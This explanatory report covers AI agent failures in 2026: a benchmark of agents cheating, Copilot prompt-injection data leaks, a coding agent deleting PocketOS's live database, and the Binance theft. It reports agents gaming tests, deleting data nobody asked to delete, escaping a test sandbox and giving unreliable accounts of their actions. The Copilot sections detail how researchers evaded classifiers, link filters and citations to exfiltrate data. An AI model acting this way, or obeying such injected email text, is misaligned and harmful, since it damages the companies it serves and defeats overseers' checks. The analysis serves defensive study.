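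The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. An agent cheated if it tampered with the scoring, reached the goal in a way that defeated its purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. In one case, an agent with instructions to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Nobody attacked the agent or tried to trick it. (Real deletions of company data have been more costly.)

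The published rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged across the scenarios. Some of the figures below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
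| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, though Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse.

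Gray Swan's highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times its lowest, which is hard to reconcile with a single gap common to the whole industry. Rabanser and colleagues, by contrast, found that the developers in their study clustered together, and called reliability an industry-wide plateau. Both findings can be true, because an agent may be erratic without cheating, and because their study covered only three developers and none of the open-weight models. But whatever keeps consistency low everywhere does not seem to apply to cheating. Some developers have evidently learned to suppress it, so a developer with a rate above 50% cannot plausibly say that nobody knows how to do better.

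However, the company's name alone is a poor guide. Google's three models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a buyer needs to know which model a product runs on. The buyer may not know this on a platform such as HubSpot Breeze, where the vendor's software selects among models. The tracker also compares models of different sizes and ages at a single point in time, so it doesn't show how fast any developer has improved or whether cheating has fallen more slowly than capability has risen.

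The exact rates are uncertain. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the scenarios. Cheating is also hard to detect. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable, and instead plants known loopholes in coding tasks so that software can tell when an agent uses one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor in its own study of cheating and treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. A difference as small as that between 0.8% and 1.1% may therefore mean little, but these problems are much less likely to explain a difference as large as that between 1% and 60%.

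A low rate in 25 scenarios does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to a cybersecurity test. Those agents came before GPT-6.2 Astra, which may well be better, but the episode shows how far an agent can go to pass a test.

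Agents may also cheat at different rates when they work in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% copied it. Labelling the cheat as rejected helped somewhat, but most agents still copied it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that runs many agents on shared work should therefore test them together and keep rejected work out of the record that other agents read.

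## Repeated data-leak flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The Princeton reliability tests left out deliberate attacks, which are a serious concern for any assistant that reads a company's email. The risk is unusually well documented for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside programs such as Outlook, Word and Teams and answers employees' questions using their company's data. Between June 2025 and December 2026, security researchers disclosed a series of flaws that could have let an outsider use Copilot to steal that data, in some cases by sending an email that nobody had to open. Microsoft fixed all of them, and no customer is known to have lost data, but the later attacks relied on the same basic weakness as the first.

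### How an email can make Copilot leak data

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the earliest of these flaws, reports that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024. Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for material relevant to a question and adds it to the text the model receives. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) lists the places it searches, including the employee's mailbox, Teams chats, OneDrive files and the company's SharePoint sites. Only employees can log in and ask Copilot questions, but an outsider can send an employee an email that Copilot's search may retrieve.

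A sales manager might ask Copilot how a contract renewal is going, and the search might return an internal price list, a chat with the finance team and an email from a stranger that mentions renewals. The email could also contain an instruction to put the most sensitive information available into a web address. The model receives the manager's request and the search results as one stretch of text, with no reliable way to tell the request from material it should only read. If it follows the stranger's instruction, its answer will contain a web address with a confidential price in it, and any computer that requests that address will send the price to the server's owner.

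The leak requires text from an outsider, data the outsider isn't allowed to see, and a way for information to leave. Ravia, whose team found EchoLeak, calls this an "LLM scope violation". An outsider without permission to read the company's files gains access to them through an email read by a model that has permission.

Reddy and Gujral contrast prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form, for example in the name field. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own command and the customer's text to the database separately, and by rejecting a name that does not look like one. But a language model takes in commands and content together, and an email can say anything, so software has no fixed format to check it against.

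### What the researchers found

The table covers four of the best-documented disclosures. "Known exploitation" means a confirmed attack on a real user.

| Flaw and date of disclosure | Finder | What the user had to do | Data exposed | Fix | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Aim Labs | Ask Copilot a question that retrieved the attacker's email | Chat history, emails, files and Teams messages that Copilot had retrieved | May 2025, after a report in January | None |
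| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Varonis | Click a link | Emails, login codes, meeting details, SharePoint and OneDrive files | By 4 June 2026 | None |
| CoSnitch, August 2026 (consumer Copilot) | Varonis and two others | Click a link | Chat history and connected accounts, such as Gmail and Google Drive | 18 August 2026, after a report in December 2025 | None |
| ReLeak (three flaws), 3 December 2026 | Cato AI Labs | Ask Copilot a question that retrieved the attacker's email | Confidential data the user could access | 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026, after reports between 29 July and 20 August | None |

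EchoLeak and ReLeak come from the same team. Cato Networks bought Aim Security, the parent of Aim Labs, in September 2025, and *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented the new flaws as a sequel to EchoLeak, one year later. Both are called "zero-click" attacks, which is slightly misleading. The victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, but must ask Copilot an ordinary question that leads it to retrieve the email. To make this more likely, the EchoLeak team wrote one long email covering many common office topics.

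CoSnitch affected Microsoft's consumer assistant, not Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft lists the product as "Copilot Web", and Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) names it as Copilot Personal. Varonis nevertheless describes the attack as taking data from enterprises. That could happen if an employee had connected a work account to the consumer product, but CoSnitch provides little evidence about the defences of the product that companies buy. Unlike the other attacks, CoSnitch could also use a malicious web page to plant an instruction in the assistant's permanent memory. The instruction would influence every later conversation until the user found and deleted it, and changing a password would not remove it.

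This list of four is incomplete. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes further flaws in both the business and consumer versions, which Microsoft has also patched. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26164 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* covers another. The number of disclosures therefore cannot show whether Copilot is becoming more or less secure, especially since more researchers may now be looking for flaws.

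Severity scores on the usual 0-to-10 scale, CVSS, give companies little help in ranking these flaws. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives EchoLeak two scores, 9.3 and 7.5. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates SearchLeak "Critical" but scores it 6.5. The assessments behind the 7.5 and the 6.5 are identical except that SearchLeak required a click. CoSnitch, a flaw in a consumer product, scored 8.8, so a company that ranked flaws by score would put it above one that exposed the company's own SharePoint files.

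### Why the defences failed

Copilot had several defences when Aim Labs attacked it in January 2025. One was a classifier, a program that screens incoming text for instructions aimed at an AI system. The researchers got past it by writing their email as though the instructions were for the human recipient and not mentioning AI. Ravia considers such emails inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect, and adds that there are few good collections of real attacks for training a classifier. Office workers routinely email each other instructions, so a filter strict enough to catch every attack would also catch many ordinary emails.

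Another defence removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only one of several ways to write a link. The researchers then turned to images, because a browser requests an image's address without a click. A browser rule, called a content security policy, allowed images only from a list of approved domains. Most of these belonged to Microsoft, and one hosted a Teams service that would fetch an outside address for anyone who asked. The browser contacted Teams, as the rule allowed, and Teams passed the data on to the researchers' server.

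Copilot also normally cites the documents it used for an answer, which might have alerted the user to a strange email. The attackers therefore included an instruction in the email telling Copilot not to mention it.

Each of these defences was sensible and would have stopped a cruder attack. Together they gave less protection than they appeared to, because the researchers could defeat them one at a time. None addressed the underlying problem: the model processed a stranger's email and the company's secrets together.

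SearchLeak avoided the email screening. Taler (2026) explains in *SearchLeak* that the instruction sat inside a link to Microsoft's own website, and Copilot's search page treated that instruction as a request from the user. Anti-phishing tools were unlikely to flag a Microsoft address. Copilot had a safeguard that made web code in its answers harmless, but it took effect only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already loaded the image in the answer by then. Bing, another approved domain, fetched the attacker's address and delivered the data.

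The ReLeak attacks exploited features that gave Copilot more ways to send data out. One again used Bing. Another had Copilot save confidential data in a link inside a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Microsoft's servers processed the file in the background and sent the data out between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file. A browser rule does not protect against this attack because the browser is not involved.

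The third ReLeak flaw was in the code interpreter, which lets Copilot write and run small programs in a sandbox. Microsoft promised in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave that sandbox. Antipov reports that the researchers broke the isolation and sent data directly out. A customer who had read the documentation would have wrongly believed the sandbox was isolated, and would have needed a test to discover the error.

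### Too little progress, or disclosure working?

Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that the Cato researchers concluded "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Microsoft's protections against prompt injection blocked none of the three new attacks. Zenity Labs had made a similar complaint in *EchoLeak*, written after the original disclosure, arguing that the same techniques still worked almost a year after researchers first made this kind of attack public.

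Microsoft seems twice to have fixed a particular flaw in Copilot without checking thoroughly for others like it. Ravia's report on EchoLeak published Copilot's list of approved domains, which included Bing, and SearchLeak later used Bing to carry data out. Microsoft's advisory of 4 June 2026 described the SearchLeak flaw as fully mitigated, but within 11 weeks Cato had reported a similar route through Bing. The second case involves the links. According to Taler, Varonis had already used that technique against Copilot Personal, in an attack called Reprompt, and was surprised that it also worked on the enterprise search page.

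Cato and Varonis both sell security products, and Ravia's report ends by recommending Aim's own guardrails. These commercial interests are a reason to be wary of their broader conclusions, including the claim that existing defences are inadequate, but not to doubt that the flaws existed, since Microsoft acknowledged and fixed them.

The record also supports a more favorable view of Microsoft. The researchers reported the flaws privately, and the details came out after Microsoft had fixed them. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had dealt with EchoLeak before any customers were affected. Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, each fix reached every customer at once, whereas a flaw in ordinary office software can remain open for years on machines that nobody updates. Microsoft also publishes advisories on flaws that require no action from customers, although it could easily have kept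 those flaws private.

It is less clear whether the repairs are getting faster. EchoLeak took about four months from report to fix. The code interpreter flaw took at most 50 days, but the other two ReLeak flaws took roughly 12 to 16 weeks and CoSnitch took eight months. Attackers who found the flaws could have used them during those periods. Microsoft credits three people separately for CoSnitch, one of them its own employee, which suggests the flaw was not especially hard to find.

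The evidence that nobody exploited these flaws is decent but incomplete. Microsoft runs the service and can search its records, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* cites the company's disclosure that nobody had used EchoLeak in a real attack. The advisories for SearchLeak and CoSnitch also mark exploitation as "No", but don't explain how Microsoft checked. A CoSnitch attack would have been easy to miss because, as Varonis warns, its outgoing requests looked exactly like the ones Copilot makes whenever it summarises a web page.

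The two readings are compatible. Disclosure worked for each flaw, in that Microsoft repaired it with no known harm. But a buyer also wants to know whether the next feature will open another route for leaks, which neither the repairs nor the advisories show. The SearchLeak advisory describes the flaw in one sentence and omits what Microsoft changed, so a customer cannot tell whether the repair covered all relays through approved domains or only the one Varonis found.

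Some fairly ordinary practices would probably have helped. After EchoLeak, Microsoft could have checked every approved domain for services that fetch outside addresses. It could also have tested each attack found in one version of Copilot against the others, and checked whether every new feature that writes files or runs code could leak data before releasing it. Such testing is becoming easier, for attackers as well as defenders. Antipov reports that Cato's researchers used AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt.

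### Designs that would remove the cause

A leak requires text from an outsider, access to private data and a way to send that data out, so removing any one of them would prevent it. But companies buy Copilot to read customers' emails, consult internal files and produce documents with pictures and links, which together require all three.

The least disruptive change is to label outside text. Reddy and Gujral suggest wrapping external emails in special markers and instructing the model never to obey commands between them. Users would lose almost nothing, and attacks would be less likely to succeed. But labels would not remove the cause of the problem, because they work only when the model follows that instruction, and a patient attacker can keep trying.

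Reddy and Gujral also recommend a firmer rule, which is to keep outside emails and internal documents in separate prompts. Microsoft's patches for EchoLeak reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using external messages in some contexts. Under this rule, the sales manager in the earlier example could ask Copilot to summarize the customer's email or the price list, but not to compare them. Reddy and Gujral accept that Copilot might ignore relevant information as a result. This might hardly affect a payroll department, but a sales team would lose much of what it pays for.

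One compromise is to have a separate model, with no access to private data or tools, read the outside email and pass on only a few fixed fields, such as a date, a price and a yes-or-no answer. Ordinary software can check those fields as it would check a form, so they could not carry an instruction. The sender could still lie about the price but could not take control of the main model. The main model would miss anything that does not fit a field, such as an unusual request or a hint that the customer is about to leave. A written summary would preserve more of this, but it might also carry the attacker's instruction.

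Another approach lets Copilot read everything but restricts what can happen afterwards. Software could record where each piece of text came from. Once an outside email entered the conversation, the software would block external images, links and network access until the conversation ended. Because the model would not control the block, it would hold even if the model followed malicious instructions in the email. This is a version of what Reddy and Gujral call provenance-based access control. But the block would have to cover every route by which data could leave, including the background processing of saved files, and it would apply much of the time, because most searches of a busy mailbox will return something from outside.

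The attacks that began with a link could be prevented with much less inconvenience to users. Copilot could put the question from the link into the search box and wait for the user to press Enter. Some people would press it without reading, but everyone else would only have to press one extra key. Attacks through email are harder to prevent because Copilot is meant to read email. Taler recommends cleaning up each part of an answer before the browser displays it, which would also inconvenience users little but would block only one route of attack.

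Customers have less control over these flaws than Microsoft does. Ravia's team found no administrator setting that would have prevented EchoLeak. But a company can reduce how much data an attack could steal. Copilot has the same access as the employee using it, so if the whole company can open an old SharePoint folder of salaries, an attack on any employee could reach it. Restricting that folder to the people who need it takes nothing useful from anyone else, and it limits the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet.

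## The PocketOS data deletion and the Binance theft

Nobody has reported losing data through the Copilot flaws, but two other incidents in 2026 did serious damage. In April, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company, with no attacker involved. In October, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and used one of the exchange's own AI tools in the theft.

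### How the agent deleted the database

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car-rental firms, use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with the hosting company Railway and used the AI coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, describes the data deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

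On Friday 24 April the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required an API token, a string of characters that lets a program send commands to Railway, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted. The agent's single request deleted the live database in nine seconds.

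Railway's API, which lets programs send it commands, required no confirmation. PocketOS's backups were in the same volume, and Railway had warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

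More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway says that the company later recovered all the customer's data. Tom's Hardware also reported an apparently complete restoration. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or a natural disaster, and SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* reports that restoring from them took about an hour.

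Other Railway customers have been less fortunate. In the support thread *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command*, bushmasterhtps asked for help, and Railway replied that it does not restore data after "user-initiated actions". In another, *Production PostgreSQL data accidentally deleted*, a member of staff said there was no system-level backup to restore from. In a third, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same check. These cases may differ technically from PocketOS's, since at least two of the customers had lost data inside a database and not a whole volume, but a company still cannot rely on a backup that its host may decline to use.

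### Disagreements about the token and the "confession"

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a weaker token. Crane says that customers cannot limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource, so every token has full power. Abdelwahab says that Railway offers tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and that customers can limit a project token to one environment. PocketOS's token had account-wide access, the broadest level. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

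Abdelwahab's description is the more specific, and narrower tokens probably did exist, but they might not have prevented the deletion. If PocketOS needed to manage domains for its live service, the token would have needed access to the live environment, where the database was. A token that could only change domains would have stopped the agent, but none of the three kinds Abdelwahab lists is limited to that.

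After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain what it had done. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises treating such details with caution because they come from the chatbot. A language model can produce a plausible explanation of an action even if it doesn't match the actual cause.

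One of the quoted rules banned destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. The deletion was a web request to Railway. It violated the rule's intent but not its wording, so a filter that enforced the rule literally would have let it through.

### Who was to blame

Crane mainly blames Cursor and Railway, and defers discussion of the model's share of responsibility. Cursor's documentation advertised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying live systems. In December 2025 a member of Cursor's team had acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting meant to stop an agent from changing anything until the user approves. Crane also points out that PocketOS paid for a flagship model and wrote explicit safety rules into the project, as vendors recommend.

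That fairly answers anyone who says PocketOS should have bought a better model, but it does not excuse leaving a powerful token where the agent could read it. In the Hacker News discussion of jeremyccrane's *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*, one programmer blamed most such accidents on people granting privileges negligently, and argued that prompting is never a strong engineering control. PocketOS had also evidently not checked where its backups were. The Daily WTF, a site about software disasters, treats the poorly supervised agent as only one of many causes.

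The most useful passages in Railway's post are about its own product, though the post emphasises the agent's behaviour. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway had therefore already built the protection PocketOS needed, but extended it to the API only in the days after the incident. Railway was also trying to attract users of coding agents and, according to Crane, had promoted a new connection for them the day before the deletion. Abdelwahab says this connection uses short-lived credentials and a fixed set of tools, but the agent at PocketOS used the older API directly.

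This also explains an odd remark by Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who told Crane that the deletion should not have been possible and that "We have evals for this." Evals are tests of how an AI system behaves. Railway runs them continuously on its own agent, which holds destructive changes for the user to review. Those tests could not protect a customer who used another company's agent that bypassed Railway's agent.

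The table lists a control at each layer that would have prevented the deletion or limited the damage.

| Layer | What went wrong | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Model (Anthropic) | It chose a deletion that nobody had requested | Stopping to ask the user, though no model does this every time |
| Coding tool (Cursor) | It sent the request without a person's approval | A block on destructive requests to outside services until someone approves them |
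| Customer's setup (PocketOS) | The agent could read a token for the live system | Keeping such tokens out of the agent's reach |
| Access rights (Railway) | A token for managing domains could delete data | Tokens limited to one kind of operation |
| Deletion (Railway) | The API deleted the volume at once | The 48-hour delay, which makes a deletion reversible |
| Backups (Railway and PocketOS) | The customer's backups were in the same volume | A recent copy elsewhere that the customer can restore |

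Crane wants a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. Asking the sender to type the volume's name would achieve little, because an agent can type it too. But a text message would hold up scripts that companies run overnight through the same API, when nobody is awake to reply. Delaying the deletion seems the better choice for a hosting company. Railway has to store the data for two more days, but legitimate scripts can run as before.

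### The earlier deletion at Replit

A similar accident had made news nine months earlier, in July 2025. The software investor Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, which also hosts what people build with it. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent later said it had panicked, an explanation that deserves as much caution as the one Crane received.

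In both cases, people relied on written instructions while the agent could still delete live data. The Replit accident had made that danger public, and by April 2026 PocketOS, Cursor and Railway had all had time to act on it, but they had only partly done so. PocketOS did its experimental work in a staging environment, but the agent could still access a token for the live system. Railway had an undo period, but it didn't cover deletions made through the API.

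The lesson spread slowly partly because Replit controlled both the agent and the hosting, so any changes it made protected only its own customers. At PocketOS, separate companies ran the agent and the hosting, and each could reasonably expect another to catch the mistake. The accidents continued after April. In July, Madden (2026) wrote in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that coding agents "keep wiping production databases". Madden's employer, Prisma, makes database software and was promoting a new version without a reset command, so it had an interest in describing the problem that way. Still, removing a dangerous command is a firmer control than telling an agent not to use it.

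### How thieves got into Binance

The Binance thieves spent about five months gaining access before they took any money. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*, a Reuters report, and Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026) summarise the investigation that the exchange published on 3 November.

In June an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on the wallets. In September a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, had several interviews with a fake company, including a video call with its supposed chief executive. The engineer then downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

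On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to attack the service that authorises transfers from Binance's wallets. They emptied five wallets of 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, in four minutes and then took bitcoin and other currencies. They were still taking money nearly four hours after the first theft.

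Binance promised to cover its customers' losses, and EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that it had replaced 98% of the affected assets by 31 October. Cryptocurrency platforms froze about $2.7 billion of the stolen money. Greig's *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (2026) reports that US authorities won court approval to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of that. The FBI blames a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, but North Korea denies the accusation.

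### What the AI tool contributed

The AI tool helped the attackers get from one engineer's computer to two colleagues' computers. This mattered because only a limited number of engineers had direct access to the wallets. But neither Constantin nor The Jerusalem Post reports what the tool was, what it could access or whether the attackers could have managed without it.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the tool the only new element. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he says the others were tampered software, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," he says. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, sees a larger role for AI. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI is making hacking "so much easier now".

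The two views are compatible, since AI may have made some steps easier without being necessary for them. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports the view of Tom Robinson of Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency. Although the laundering involved about 40,000 transactions, it looked to him like ordinary automation with human oversight. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security experts believe North Korean hacking groups use AI to research targets and deceive people. AI could therefore have helped with the fake interviews, but the experts' belief isn't evidence that it did. An FBI agent told Greig it was unclear whether the thieves had used FaceStealer, a scheme of fake video meetings that sometimes includes AI-generated footage.

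Segal and Zhao both have something to gain from their accounts. Segal's company sells a system that detects suspicious activity on video calls, and Binance looks less careless if new technology made the theft easy. The known facts may also change. On 30 October Binance's *Security Incident Update* pointed to a single engineer's laptop, but a day later the chief executive, Richard Teng, reported further points of entry. He also said the attackers had destroyed many of their traces. That makes any reconstruction less certain, including of how they used the AI tool.

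A safer AI tool might not have prevented the theft, because by 20 October the attackers already controlled a computer inside the company and might have found another way to reach the wallet developers. Some cheaper precautions would have applied earlier in the attack. Segal recommends running unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the company can delete after use. He also wants companies to promise not to punish staff who report that they ran something suspicious while job-hunting. Otherwise an engineer in that position has a good reason to keep quiet. Segal has no information on whether this happened at Binance.

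A strict cap on what the transfer service could release without a second person's approval would probably have reduced the loss, however the thieves got in. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance has since rebuilt systems and retired the affected engineers' credentials. Those measures should shut out the intruders, but they do not in themselves limit what an internal AI tool can do for the next person who takes over an employee's computer.

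A more cautious model would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, but it might not stop a thief using a stolen work computer. The thief can look like a legitimate employee, and an AI tool that follows its user's instructions may follow the thief's too. Limiting what the tool can access helps in both situations.

### How common such incidents are

The rise in the AI Incident Database's yearly total from 233 to 362, mentioned earlier, is an increase of 55%. The total covers AI incidents of every kind, many of them outside business, and it depends on three things:

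reported incidents = uses of AI × failures per use × share of failures that get reported

If the share of failures that gets reported stayed the same, the change in the failure rate depends on how much AI use grew. The rate stayed the same if use also grew by 55%, fell by about 22% if use doubled, and rose by about 29% if use grew by only 20%. The Census Bureau's figures on the share of US firms using AI don't show how much use grew, because a firm that goes from one agent to a hundred still counts once.

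The share of failures that get reported is just as uncertain. Crane publicised the PocketOS deletion and invited reporters to get in touch. Binance could hardly have kept its theft quiet, since it had to shut for several days. But a company that loses a database and restores it from the previous day's backup has little reason to tell anyone. Surveys of companies can pick up some unpublicised incidents, though they depend on what respondents know and will admit.

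Very different events also count equally in the totals. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page groups several reports of the PocketOS deletion under one incident, which avoids counting it more than once. But a deletion that the host later reversed can still count as much as a theft of billions. Whether the Binance theft is an AI incident is also debatable, because little of it seems to have depended on AI. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might count too, although it happened during a test and not in a customer's business.

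Early descriptions can be wrong as well. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. According to Crane, the 30 hours were the time PocketOS had waited for an answer about recovery, and Railway later restored the data.

Hosting companies can better measure a failure rate. Railway now holds every deleted volume for 48 hours, so it could count how many volumes agents deleted and how many of those deletions customers reversed. It would need a way to tell an agent's requests from an ordinary script's, and some reversals would only mean that a customer had changed their mind.

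## Release decisions at AI labs under competition

PocketOS could have restricted what its agent could delete, but only Anthropic could decide when Claude Opus 4.6 was ready to sell. Model developers make these decisions while rivals prepare similar products, so they may lose customers with each extra week of testing. OpenAI is a useful case because it published its release rules in 2025 and had to apply the strictest of them in 2026. People familiar with OpenAI's testing complained that it had become rushed, yet the company later slowed work on its strongest model, at some disadvantage to itself. One company's record isn't enough to judge the whole industry, but it gives an example of competitive pressure and of what can limit it.

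### The reported cut in testing time

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to check new models for dangers. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and described the tests as less thorough, with fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called the change "reckless" and thought the company should be getting more cautious. Both articles connect the shorter tests with OpenAI's race against its competitors.

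Four days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI released a new version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing catastrophic risks. When a reporter asked about the shorter tests, a spokesperson pointed to that document. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), partly answers the question. It states that the company could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep pace. Experts would still carry out slower "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measured the right things.

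A shorter test is not always worse, since software can put thousands of questions to a model in an afternoon and a small update may need less testing than GPT-4 did. But the framework's examples of deep dives include laboratory studies of biological risk, which can't be finished in a few days. An internal committee decides whether a model needs a deep dive, and the framework's main text sets no minimum period for testing.

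The allegation comes from unnamed people, but there are eight of them, which makes it harder to dismiss than a complaint from one disgruntled employee. They also complained about the thoroughness of testing, which OpenAI's point about automation only partly answers. Without knowing how many hours experts spent on each model and how many serious faults were found only after release, an outsider can't tell how much of the lost testing time would have been useful.

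### What OpenAI requires before a release

A release gate is a condition that must be met before a system goes into use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets gates for models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research.

OpenAI's process begins with automated tests, whose results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The committee decides whether a model has reached one of two thresholds. A "High" model significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A "Critical" model could create a danger with no real precedent, so it needs safeguards even during development.

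When an OpenAI model crosses a threshold, staff write a report that lists the ways it could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each, and the evidence that the safeguards work. The safety committee then recommends a release, more testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee. This means that executives who have to worry about Google's upcoming launches can overrule the safety committee.

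An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because of how it handles the level of assurance. The criticism seems fair. The safety committee must be "confident" that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but sensible people could disagree, given the same test results, about whether the safeguards meet that standard.

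The gates also cover only very large disasters. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The $6.3 billion theft from Binance would fall far short of that threshold. OpenAI says its other safety work addresses smaller harms.

### When a rival releases without safeguards

The 2025 framework also contains a clause about competitors. Suppose another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, provided that it:

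- rigorously confirms what the rival has done
- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

A reasonable argument for this is that if anyone can already get dangerous instructions from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing to give them, and its strict filters may still block legitimate researchers. OpenAI says it included the last condition "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

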